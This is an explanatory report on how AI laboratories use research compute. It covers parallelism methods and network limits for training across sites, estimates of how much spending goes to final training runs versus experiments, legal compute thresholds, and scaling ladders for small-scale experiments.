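# Compute for AI research: concentrated clusters or work spread over many sites

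## What does AI research use its chips for, and how can the work be spread out?

Artificial intelligence laboratories build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, on *accelerators*. These are graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and other chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. A *cluster* is a group of accelerators on a network fast enough for them to work on one job, and a *site* is one datacenter campus. Laboratories use some of their accelerators to serve customers. The computation used to develop models is *research compute*, and a laboratory can put it in one very large cluster or spread it over sites hundreds of kilometres apart. Only some jobs run equally well either way.

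Engineers count computation in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A language model is mostly a stack of large matrices, whose entries are its *parameters*. It takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about 4 more, so training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single TPU would need almost 900 years for this at 50% *utilisation*, the share of a chip's peak rate that a job achieves (often called MFU). At the same utilisation, 18,823 TPUs would take about 17 days, by the arithmetic in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How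 To Scale Your Model*.

### The life of a model

Work on a new model begins with small experiments. Many of these are *ablations*, runs that change or remove one ingredient of the training recipe to measure its effect. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, for example, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on chips lent by outside contributors, and ran separate trials with 1-billion-parameter models to find out how unequal the chips could be before training suffered. (A ratio of 10 to 1 did no harm.)

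Results from small models are only useful if they carry over to large ones. Researchers therefore train a series of models of increasing size and fit a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) from its size, training data and compute. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists these predictable trends among the reasons models have grown beyond what any single machine can train.

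Meanwhile, other jobs prepare the data. Programs remove duplicates and junk from web pages, classifiers score what remains, and existing models generate *synthetic data* such as rephrased documents and worked solutions. Before committing its largest cluster for weeks, a laboratory may also do a *de-risking run*, a large trial to find problems that small experiments miss, such as numerical instability or software that fails on thousands of chips.

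The *final training run* then produces the released model, usually in several phases. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, then on 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality data (about a fifth of it synthetic web text), and finally on 14.8 billion tokens of fine-tuning data for chat. Leading laboratories add a long stage of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, or *rollouts*, at tasks such as mathematics problems and software repairs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Evaluation jobs test the model throughout. Serving, which runs the finished model for customers after release, falls outside research compute.

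The final training run is one job among many, and it takes only a minority of a laboratory's research compute. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company's account of its newest datacenters, describes training as having "evolved from a single monolithic job into a range of workloads". These workloads differ greatly in how much their parts depend on one another. A hundred ablations are separate jobs, and their results don't have to be brought together until a researcher compares them. In the final run, however, every chip needs new numbers from other chips at every step.

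### One training step, and how to divide it

A training step starts with a *batch* of text, often millions of tokens. In the *forward pass*, the model processes the batch layer by layer. Each layer computes a set of numbers, the *activations*, and passes them to the next, and the last layer yields predictions and a loss. The *backward pass* goes through the layers in reverse to compute the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. An optimiser then applies the *update*, a small change to each parameter, and the next step starts from the new values. Covenant-72B went through more than 110,000 such steps.

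A single chip would take 900 years, and it also has too little memory. Each parameter takes up about 10 bytes, including the running averages that a common optimiser keeps, so a chip with 96 gigabytes has room for about 9 billion parameters before it stores any activations. Engineers have four main ways to divide the work among chips.

*Data parallelism* gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Each copy runs the forward and backward passes independently. Once per step, a network operation called an *all-reduce* averages the gradients across all copies and returns the result to each, so every copy makes the same update. Much of this communication can overlap with computation, because the backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers before those of the earlier ones. A variant called fully sharded data parallelism saves memory by storing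 only a slice of the parameters on each chip and fetching the rest just before each layer needs them. Engineers typically use this variant inside a cluster and plain data parallelism between clusters.

*Tensor parallelism* splits each layer's matrices across several chips, so that they share the layer's arithmetic. The chips then have to combine their partial results within the layer, through exchanges called all-reduces. There are four per layer in each step, according to *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025). The next multiplication cannot start until the exchange has finished, so little of the communication can overlap with other work. On the TPUs in the textbook's example, communication becomes the bottleneck for most models somewhere between 8 and 16 chips.

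*Pipeline parallelism* puts consecutive blocks of layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Traffic is light because only the activations at the boundary between two blocks are sent forward and only the matching gradients are sent back. However, the last chip sits idle until the first has produced some output. Engineers reduce this idle time by splitting the batch into microbatches that pass through the chips one after another.

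*Expert parallelism* applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. It places the experts on different chips, so tokens must be sent to their experts in an all-to-all exchange before each expert layer and returned in another after it. According to *HybridEP* (2025), this traffic is so heavy and frequent that almost nobody runs the method outside high-performance clusters.

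The volumes are easy to estimate. Avesani and colleagues give the size of the gradient as parameters × bytes per number, and the size of a set of activations as tokens × model width × bytes per number. Covenant-72B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. At 2 bytes per number, and with one copy of the model processing a million tokens per step, the formulas give:

| Method | What the chips exchange | When | Size per step |
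|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 144 GB |
| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients | At each boundary between blocks, for each microbatch | 33 GB per boundary |
| Tensor | Activations and their gradients | Four times in every layer | 5.2 TB |
| Expert | Activations of the routed tokens | Before and after every expert layer | Grows with the number of experts per token |

These figures are data sizes, and the traffic can be larger. A common form of all-reduce moves about twice the gradient's size over each participant's link. The gradient stays at 144 GB however many tokens the copy processes, while the other entries grow with the batch. Processing more text between exchanges therefore reduces data parallelism's communication per token, but this is useful only until larger batches stop improving the training.

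Large runs combine several methods. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, and also split long texts across chips. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, used pipeline and 64-way expert parallelism without tensor parallelism, partly because its GPUs had slower links within each server. According to Avraham and colleagues, engineers usually put the method with the heaviest communication on the fastest links, and methods with lighter communication on slower ones. Because the chips work in lockstep, one failure can stall the whole run. The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

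### How fast the connections are

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Network engineers quote it in bits, and eight bits make a byte. Latency is how long a signal takes to cross the link. Bandwidth falls and latency rises in steps as the distance grows.

Chips communicate fastest within a rack. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA lists as in full production, 72 GPUs share a fabric that gives each one 3.6 terabytes per second, or 1.8 in each direction. Beyond the rack, NVIDIA provides 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second per GPU, a ninth of the one-way rate within the rack. The drop is smaller for Meta's own accelerator. *HCCL* (2026), which describes its communication software, reports 800 gigabytes per second within a 16-chip rack and 200 beyond it.

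Latency also rises with distance. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, report that in Meta's clusters, compared with a message within a rack, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same section of a building, 15 times as long to reach another section, and 30 times as long to reach another building. The links between sections and between buildings are *oversubscribed* by a factor of 2.8, meaning the chips could together send 2.8 times as much data as the links can carry.

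| Tier | Bandwidth | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | 1.8 TB/s per GPU each way (Vera Rubin) | The baseline, on the order of microseconds |
| Within a building | 0.2 TB/s per GPU (Vera Rubin) | 7 to 15 times the baseline (Meta) |
| Between buildings on a campus | About a third of what the chips could send (Meta) | 30 times the baseline (Meta) |
| Between cities | Shared long-distance fibre, up to 400 Tb/s for Microsoft's whole network | 5 microseconds per km each way |
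| Public internet | Hundreds of megabits per second per participant | Round trips of tens to hundreds of milliseconds |

Bandwidth between sites depends largely on money. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), on the network behind a one-gigawatt cluster, reports 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions. Divided among 100,000 GPUs, that would be 160 to 480 gigabits per second each, a sizeable fraction of what a GPU gets inside a building. Lockwood's notes on training across clusters record a Microsoft executive's 2025 claim of 400 terabits per second for the company's long-distance AI network. Divided among the same number of GPUs, that would be 4 gigabits per second each.

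Spending more does much less to reduce latency. Light in standard fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre each way. Hollow-core fibre cuts that by about a third. Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*, so a signal between them takes at least 5.6 milliseconds through standard fibre, and longer over any real cable route. Microsoft's *Azure network latency* lists median round trips, measured in June 2025, of 10 milliseconds between two regions in the eastern United States, about 70 from the east coast to the west, and about 200 from the eastern United States to eastern Australia.

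Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, model the time for a message as its size divided by the bandwidth, plus the distance divided by the speed of the signal. A 100-megabyte message takes 1 millisecond to send on a link of 100 gigabytes per second. If the link is 1,000 kilometres long, travel time adds 5 milliseconds, which extra bandwidth cannot shorten.

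Distance therefore slows training much more when chips exchange data in every layer than when they do so once per step. If tensor parallelism on the 80-layer model ran between Wisconsin and Atlanta, its 320 exchanges would add at least 1.8 seconds of waiting per batch, even with unlimited bandwidth. A whole step in a datacenter often takes less than one second. The distance would add 5.6 milliseconds to a single exchange of gradients, or a small multiple of that if the all-reduce sends its messages in several rounds.

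Bandwidth is also a severe limit on the public internet. Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-art in Decentralized Training* gives the example of a 1-billion-parameter model, whose 2-gigabyte gradient takes 16 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. At that speed, each training step of the 72-billion-parameter model would require about 19 minutes to send the gradient.

### Three meanings of "distributed"

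People use "distributed" for three arrangements that make quite different demands on a network.

A laboratory can run *separate jobs at separate sites*, such as ablations in one datacenter and data generation in another. Each job stays inside one cluster, so the long-distance links carry only datasets, finished models and results.

A company can also *split one job over several of its own sites*. According to Lockwood's notes, Google did this for its first Gemini models, with a copy of the model in each group of 4,096 TPUs and data parallelism between the groups. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. A company that works this way controls every chip and can lease or lay as much fibre as it will pay for.

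Finally, *many owners can run one job over the internet*, as the teams behind Covenant-72B and Agora did. They had to cope with slow links, mismatched chips, and participants who joined and left without warning (Agora had 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days). Such projects rely on methods that send data rarely or compress it heavily, and DiLoCo is the best known of these.

In *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish "organizational" decentralization, which has one owner, from "community-driven" decentralization, which has many. Their survey of training methods leaves out separate jobs run at separate sites, because these need no new method. Company announcements are less careful to distinguish separate jobs from a single job split across sites. Microsoft uses "superfactory" both for moving varied workloads between its sites and for training jobs too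 large for any single site. Success at moving workloads is no evidence about training across sites, and a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet is little evidence of what a company can do with petabits of private fibre.

The amount of computation a job does for each byte it sends matters in all three arrangements. Tensor parallelism on the 72-billion-parameter model yields about 80,000 FLOP per byte. Data parallelism with a million tokens per copy yields 3 million, and doubling the tokens doubles that figure. An ablation that trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, entirely at one site, takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even if all of its training text, some 80 gigabytes, had to be sent in and the finished model sent back, the job would still do about 1.5 billion FLOP per byte. Where AI research can happen depends on how much each kind of work must communicate per unit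 of computation, and on which links can carry that much without leaving the chips idle.

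## How much compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs?

AI companies publish very little about how they divide their research compute. The best public estimates, from the research institute Epoch AI, put final training runs at roughly a tenth to a quarter of what three companies spent on compute for research and development (R&D). The figures for total R&D compute spending come from company accounts or press reports about them, but Epoch has to work out the cost of the final runs from cluster sizes or estimates of FLOP.

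### OpenAI in 2024

For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from reports in The Information and The New York Times. OpenAI's 2024 bill included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models, mostly for customers) and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Amortising a cost means charging it to the accounts in instalments, so Epoch took the $1 billion to be one instalment of a larger sum. It assumed two equal instalments, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total to $6.8 billion. Epoch combined training and research into $5 billion of R&D compute because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

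The two-year amortisation schedule is a guess, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Epoch puts the final runs at about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute. The share would be 12% with no adjustment for amortisation and 8% with a three-year schedule. Even if all the research compute is left out, final runs are only a sixth of the $3 billion for training.

The $500 million covers models that OpenAI released or announced between about the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The main ones are GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the December preview of o3 and the video model Sora Turbo. Epoch counted only the runs that directly produced the released versions and left out de-risking runs.

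GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the money. Epoch had better evidence about its cluster than about its FLOP, so it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the price of renting a chip for an hour. It gave each input a low and a high value, meant as the 10th and 90th percentiles. The middle column below uses round values from inside those ranges:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
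| NVIDIA H100 chips | 40,000 | 65,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 125 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2 | $3 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

In the middle case, 65,000 chips running around the clock for 125 days use 195 million chip-hours, which cost $390 million at $2 each. The low and high columns are less likely than they look, since all three inputs would have to be low or high together. Even the high case, plus about $100 million for the other models, would put final runs at only about 26% of R&D compute.

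The chip count is based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate of that site. The count could be too low, because OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5 and any chips outside Goodyear would add to the cost.

For the other models, Epoch estimated training FLOP and converted them to dollars. It put GPT-4o at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $19 million to $94 million at 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. It put Sora Turbo at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, or about $2 million to $190 million. Epoch assumed that the extra training behind the reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and their relatives) used 1% to 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on. These are rough guesses, but none is uncertain enough to raise the share of compute spent on final training runs from a tenth to a half.

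The decision to release a model can change the share of compute counted as final training runs more than any of these errors. GPT-4.5 accounts for nearly four fifths of the estimated cost of final runs. If OpenAI had not released it, the same compute would have been used, but the share counted as final training runs would have been about 2%.

The spending totals also have weaknesses. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. As a cross-check, Epoch notes that OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost a great deal of money, which is consistent with spending about $6 billion on compute. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, but this doesn't affect the split within R&D.

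### MiniMax and Z.ai

One company in one year is thin evidence. In January 2026 two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Both also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended Epoch's estimate to them:

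| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs, share | Final runs, implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Q3 2024 to Q2 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

A company pays for a model's compute some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later. For MiniMax, those were the models released in calendar 2025.

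They then converted FLOP into dollars by dividing a model's FLOP by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the hourly price. A chip's FLOP per hour is its peak rate per second times its utilisation times 3,600. For example, the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, so at 25% utilisation it does 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. Training Llama 3 70B, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would therefore take 7.1 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million at $2 each.

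Neither the utilisation nor the price is public, so Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a pre-training utilisation of 15% to 35%. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from these ranges 50,000 times and recalculating the total each time to get a spread of plausible answers. Each draw applied one price and one utilisation to all of a company's models, because they reasoned that both depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors therefore don't cancel out between models, and the resulting intervals are wide.

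Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating text. The article's main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%. The published shares are probably based on the appendix's range, since the appendix describes the simulation in more detail, but the article doesn't specify which was used. The geometric mean is about 10% for the higher range and 3% for the lower, so the same reinforcement learning takes about three times as much chip time under the lower range. Suppose reinforcement learning made up a tenth of the FLOP in MiniMax's models. If the published 22.6% share for the company's final runs used the lower range, switching to the higher one would reduce it to about 16%. If it used the higher range, switching would raise it to about 32%, which is still a minority.

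Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax has not disclosed enough to determine the model's training compute. Denain and Wu estimated that training cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million, and justified this estimate on the basis that Hailuo brought in about a third of the company's 2025 revenue. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but leaves the research behind Hailuo in the denominator.

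The spending figures for MiniMax also conflict. The $141 million covers four quarters, but a separate breakdown by Epoch AI, with page references to the prospectus, gives $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025 alone. Both can't be right, because spending in the last quarter of 2024 would have to be negative. If the nine-month figure is correct, the four-quarter total is higher than $141 million and the share spent on final runs is lower than 22.6%.

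For Z.ai, the same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025 and leaves only $33 million for the previous half-year. Because spending grew more than fivefold between the two periods, the result depends heavily on how spending is matched to releases. Z.ai's figure also covers only fees paid to outside compute providers, not the cost of hardware it owned.

Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. Such a company can read the leaders' papers, train on their models' outputs, or learn from them that something is possible, so it should be able to put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its split between experiments and final runs is close to OpenAI's. Estimates for three companies, with wide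 error bars, can't settle the question, and MiniMax's split looks much like the others' once Hailuo is excluded.

### What other companies disclose

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing in the autumn of 2026 contain much larger and more recent numbers, but they divide the compute differently. The company's "compute and infrastructure expense" was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers by the company's estimate, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving therefore cost less than $3 billion, while revenue for the same half-year was $16.3 billion.

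Anthropic's compute spending rose again in the third quarter, to nearly $10 billion. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You compares this with $433 million in all of 2023.

R&D compute also exceeded inference compute at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, which leaves $2.7 billion of costs, and treated all of those costs as compute. At MiniMax, R&D compute was almost four times inference compute in the first three quarters of 2025, and at Z.ai it was twenty times inference compute in the first half.

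None of these figures separates experiments from final runs. Anthropic's could be consistent with a final-run share of 5% or 50%. They do show that R&D, which includes both, accounts for the larger part of the company's compute and costs billions of dollars a quarter.

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that laboratories report how they allocate compute, and it included figures for one week of its own. From July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute, and research carried out by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These figures divide the work by its purpose and by who did it, so they don't show how much went to final training runs, which could fall on either side of each division.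 A single week would also be a poor guide to that share, because a final run may occupy a large cluster for months and then stop.

The other large developers disclose less:

- **OpenAI.** Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, as Epoch AI notes. That implies about $17 billion for 2025. A leaked financial statement points to a similar amount: OpenAI had costs of $34 billion that year and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Neither figure separates research from serving.
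- **SpaceX**, which owns the developer xAI. A passage of its own share filing, quoted by Willison (2026), describes training the Grok 5 model at its Colossus II site while renting capacity there and at Colossus to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It gives no split for the company's own use.
- **Google.** Google DeepMind works inside a parent company that owns an enormous number of chips and uses many of them for other things. Epoch AI can estimate what Google owns, but not all of that capacity goes to the AI laboratory.

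The evidence on final runs therefore still covers only OpenAI in 2024 and two small companies in 2024 and 2025. Compute budgets have since grown several times over, and reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training, so the share of compute that goes to final runs could have risen or fallen. Final runs don't automatically grow with the budget. GPT-5, for example, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

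### From dollars to computation

Epoch's three figures are all shares of spending. The shares of FLOP will differ, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. During experiments, chips sit idle between runs, jobs crash, and researchers stop to debug, whereas engineers tune a final run for weeks to keep its hardware busy. A dollar therefore probably buys more computation in a final run than in experiments, as Denain and Wu acknowledge.

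They don't estimate how much more, but the effect is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the share of spending that goes to final runs, and let *r* be the utilisation in final runs divided by the utilisation in all other R&D. If every chip-hour costs the same, final runs' share of FLOP is *sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*).

| Company | Share of spending | Share of FLOP if *r* = 2 | Share of FLOP if *r* = 3 | *r* at which final runs reach half |
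|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 18% | 24% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% | 30% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% | 47% | 3.4 |

The conclusion that final training runs use less than half of research FLOP is safe for OpenAI. At 35% utilisation, final runs would make up half only if the rest of its research compute averaged less than 4% utilisation. The conclusion is much less secure for MiniMax. If utilisation were three times as high in final runs as in other work, final runs would make up close to half of its research FLOP, and the uncertainty about Hailuo could push their share above half.

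FLOP is the better measure of how much computation went into finding a training recipe. Chip-hours are more useful for deciding where to put datacenters, because an idle chip reserved for an experiment takes up as much space as a busy one. Spending tracks chip-hours fairly well as long as prices are similar.

### What the other 90% contains

"Experiments" is a loose name for everything other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch's remainder includes ablations on small models, synthetic data, de-risking runs, basic research and large models that the company trained and then abandoned. Ablations can run in separate buildings, but an abandoned model as large as GPT-4.5 needed the same kind of cluster as GPT-4.5, and a de-risking run may be meant to test that cluster. So only part of the 90% of compute that isn't final training could run anywhere.

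No company has published the breakdown, but Epoch's numbers put a rough ceiling on the share spent on very large runs. If OpenAI had used a cluster of 65,000 chips, the middle estimate, only for very large runs throughout 2024, released or not, it would have cost $1.14 billion at $2 per chip-hour, or 23% of its R&D compute spending. With 100,000 chips, the share would have been 35%. The full $5 billion would have rented about 285,000 H100s for the year, so most of the R&D compute must have been on chips outside that cluster.

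The ceiling applies only to work that needed a cluster of that size. Some of the remaining chips were surely in other clusters of thousands or tens of thousands, running jobs that also needed fast networks. OpenAI's older chips rented for less than $2 an hour, which would make the number of chips outside the largest cluster even higher.

A disclosure scheme could close this gap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes one for a different purpose, to let outsiders verify that a company has slowed its work on more capable AI. Each company would log every workload with its chip-hours, chip type, time, code and data, and an outside auditor would check the totals. The scheme's "capabilities" R&D category covers experiments, data generation, training and the internal use of models for any of these, so the published summary would still not isolate final runs, but the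 underlying log would. The log would also record idle compute, such as spare chips, downtime and newly delivered racks, which accounts based on spending include in research costs without listing it separately.

### What legal thresholds count

Several laws use a model's training compute, which is much less than a laboratory's research compute, to decide whether the model needs extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations.

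The two laws treat the work around the main run differently:

| Kind of work | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data for the model | Counts | The definition does not mention it |
| Ablations and other exploratory runs | The Act does not mention them | The definition does not mention them |

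A recital in the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front, extends the compute count to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. This seems to exclude ablations, because the recital concerns computation that goes into a particular model and an ablation produces a separate model that researchers throw away. One could argue, though, that an ablation is also intended to improve the eventual model. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes responsible as a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

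SB 53 measures a model's training compute by adding the original run to any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The law applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model above its compute threshold. An abandoned run could therefore count if it was large enough, but a thousand small experiments could not, however much compute they used in total.

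At 30% utilisation, the middle estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 training run comes to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the Californian threshold and twenty times the European one. If OpenAI had spent all of its other $4.5 billion of 2024 R&D compute spending on H100s at $2 an hour and used them at only 10% utilisation, the total would come to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the GPT-4.5 run. The part used for ablations would count toward neither threshold.

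A compute threshold for single models makes sense for identifying models that may be dangerous, since the danger doesn't depend on how many failed attempts came before the model. But it is a poor measure of how much research a company can do, and it sets no limit on a competitor who learns the training method from others and pays only for the final run. Dean and Larsen propose counting compute across the whole company instead. They suggest first publishing the total as part of the safety framework that SB 53 already requires from large developers.

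## How large must an experiment be to tell researchers something?

If small training runs reliably show which of two recipes will make the better large model, a laboratory can split its research into thousands of independent jobs and run them almost anywhere. Otherwise, some experiments have to run at near full size, which takes most of the biggest cluster.

A small ablation costs far less than a large trial run. Training 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is about 84 hours of work for one H100, so a server with eight of them finishes in ten or eleven hours, for about $170 at $2 per chip-hour. If a laboratory plans a final run of 10²⁷ FLOP and sets aside a tenth as much compute for ablations, it could run more than 800,000 of this size. A single trial run using the same compute would occupy 65,000 H100s for about 45 days.

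Training compute rises with the square of a model's size, because a model with twice as many parameters needs twice the arithmetic per token and is usually trained on twice as many tokens. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, estimate that training one model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million, or 65,536 models with 4 million.

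### How a scaling ladder works

Developers seldom rely on a single small size. They build a *scaling ladder*, a series of models of increasing size, and test each proposed change on several rungs. The developer Reflection describes a recent one in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are *active*, meaning that they take part in processing any one token. Its ladder goes from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Every rung has the same ratio of training tokens to active parameters and the same ratio of width to depth. The method has four steps:

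1. Researchers train the baseline recipe on every rung and fit a scaling law to the results, L(C) = aCᵇ + c. Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows.
2. They work out good training settings for each rung, because a badly tuned run can make a good idea look bad.
3. They train the changed recipe on the same rungs. For each result, they use the baseline law to find how much compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss, and divide that by the compute the run used. An answer of 1.1 means that the baseline would need 10% more.
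4. If the gain holds from rung to rung, they extrapolate it to the final size. Reflection periodically bundled many changes, trained the next larger rung with all of them, and adopted the result as its new baseline if the projection held.

Reflection disregards gains below 5%, since chance differences between runs can be that large. It also found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, so the ladder has a minimum useful size. If every rung keeps the final run's ratio of about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, the costs for H100s at 40% utilisation are roughly:

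| Active parameters | FLOP | H100-hours | Chips needed to finish in about six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1,070 | 8 |
| 6 billion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 154,000 | 1,024 |
| 23.4 billion (final run) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | 16,384 |

The smaller test runs each fit on a single server. Runs at the largest test size need a cluster, and fifteen of them use as much compute as the final run, so it makes sense to test several changes together at that size. The combined runs also revealed that some changes affected one another.

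Small models are also trained on less text, which can distort a comparison. Beam's final run went through its code data more than twice on average, while a small model drawing on the same collection would not repeat any of it. Reflection therefore shrank the data for each rung in proportion, so that every model repeated its data about as often as the final one would. The best number of repetitions is also hard to extrapolate. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a line through the best values for models of 35 and 50 million parameters gave 24 repetitions at 80 million, but the best value at that size was 8.

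### Carrying the settings up

*Hyperparameters* are settings researchers choose before training. The most important is usually the learning rate, which scales the size of every update. The best values change as models grow, and nobody can afford dozens of full-size runs to find them.

The first widely used answer was the *maximal update parameterisation*, or muP, from 2021. It adjusts each layer's initial parameters and learning rate according to the model's width, so that the best learning rate for a narrow model is also best for a wide one. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that muP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, the best learning rate stays the same across widths mainly because of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

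The length of the run matters too. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best learning rate falls roughly with the cube root of training length, even under muP. Reflection used an exponent of 0.32, close to the cube root's 0.33. Under either rule, doubling the number of tokens lowers the best learning rate by about 20%.

*How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that muP makes some mixture-of-experts models perform worse as they grow, and that a revised set of rules restores the transfer of settings from small models to large ones. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) transferred separate settings for each part of a model from smaller models to a run with 7.2 billion parameters, but also found that learning rates from very small models were poor choices for larger ones.

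The transfer doesn't have to be exact, because larger models train well with a wider range of settings. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings at several model sizes and found that the share that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

### How far a forecast reaches

OpenAI drew attention to ladders (series of increasingly large training runs) in 2023, when it reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It did not disclose how much compute the runs used, so outsiders could not check the forecast.

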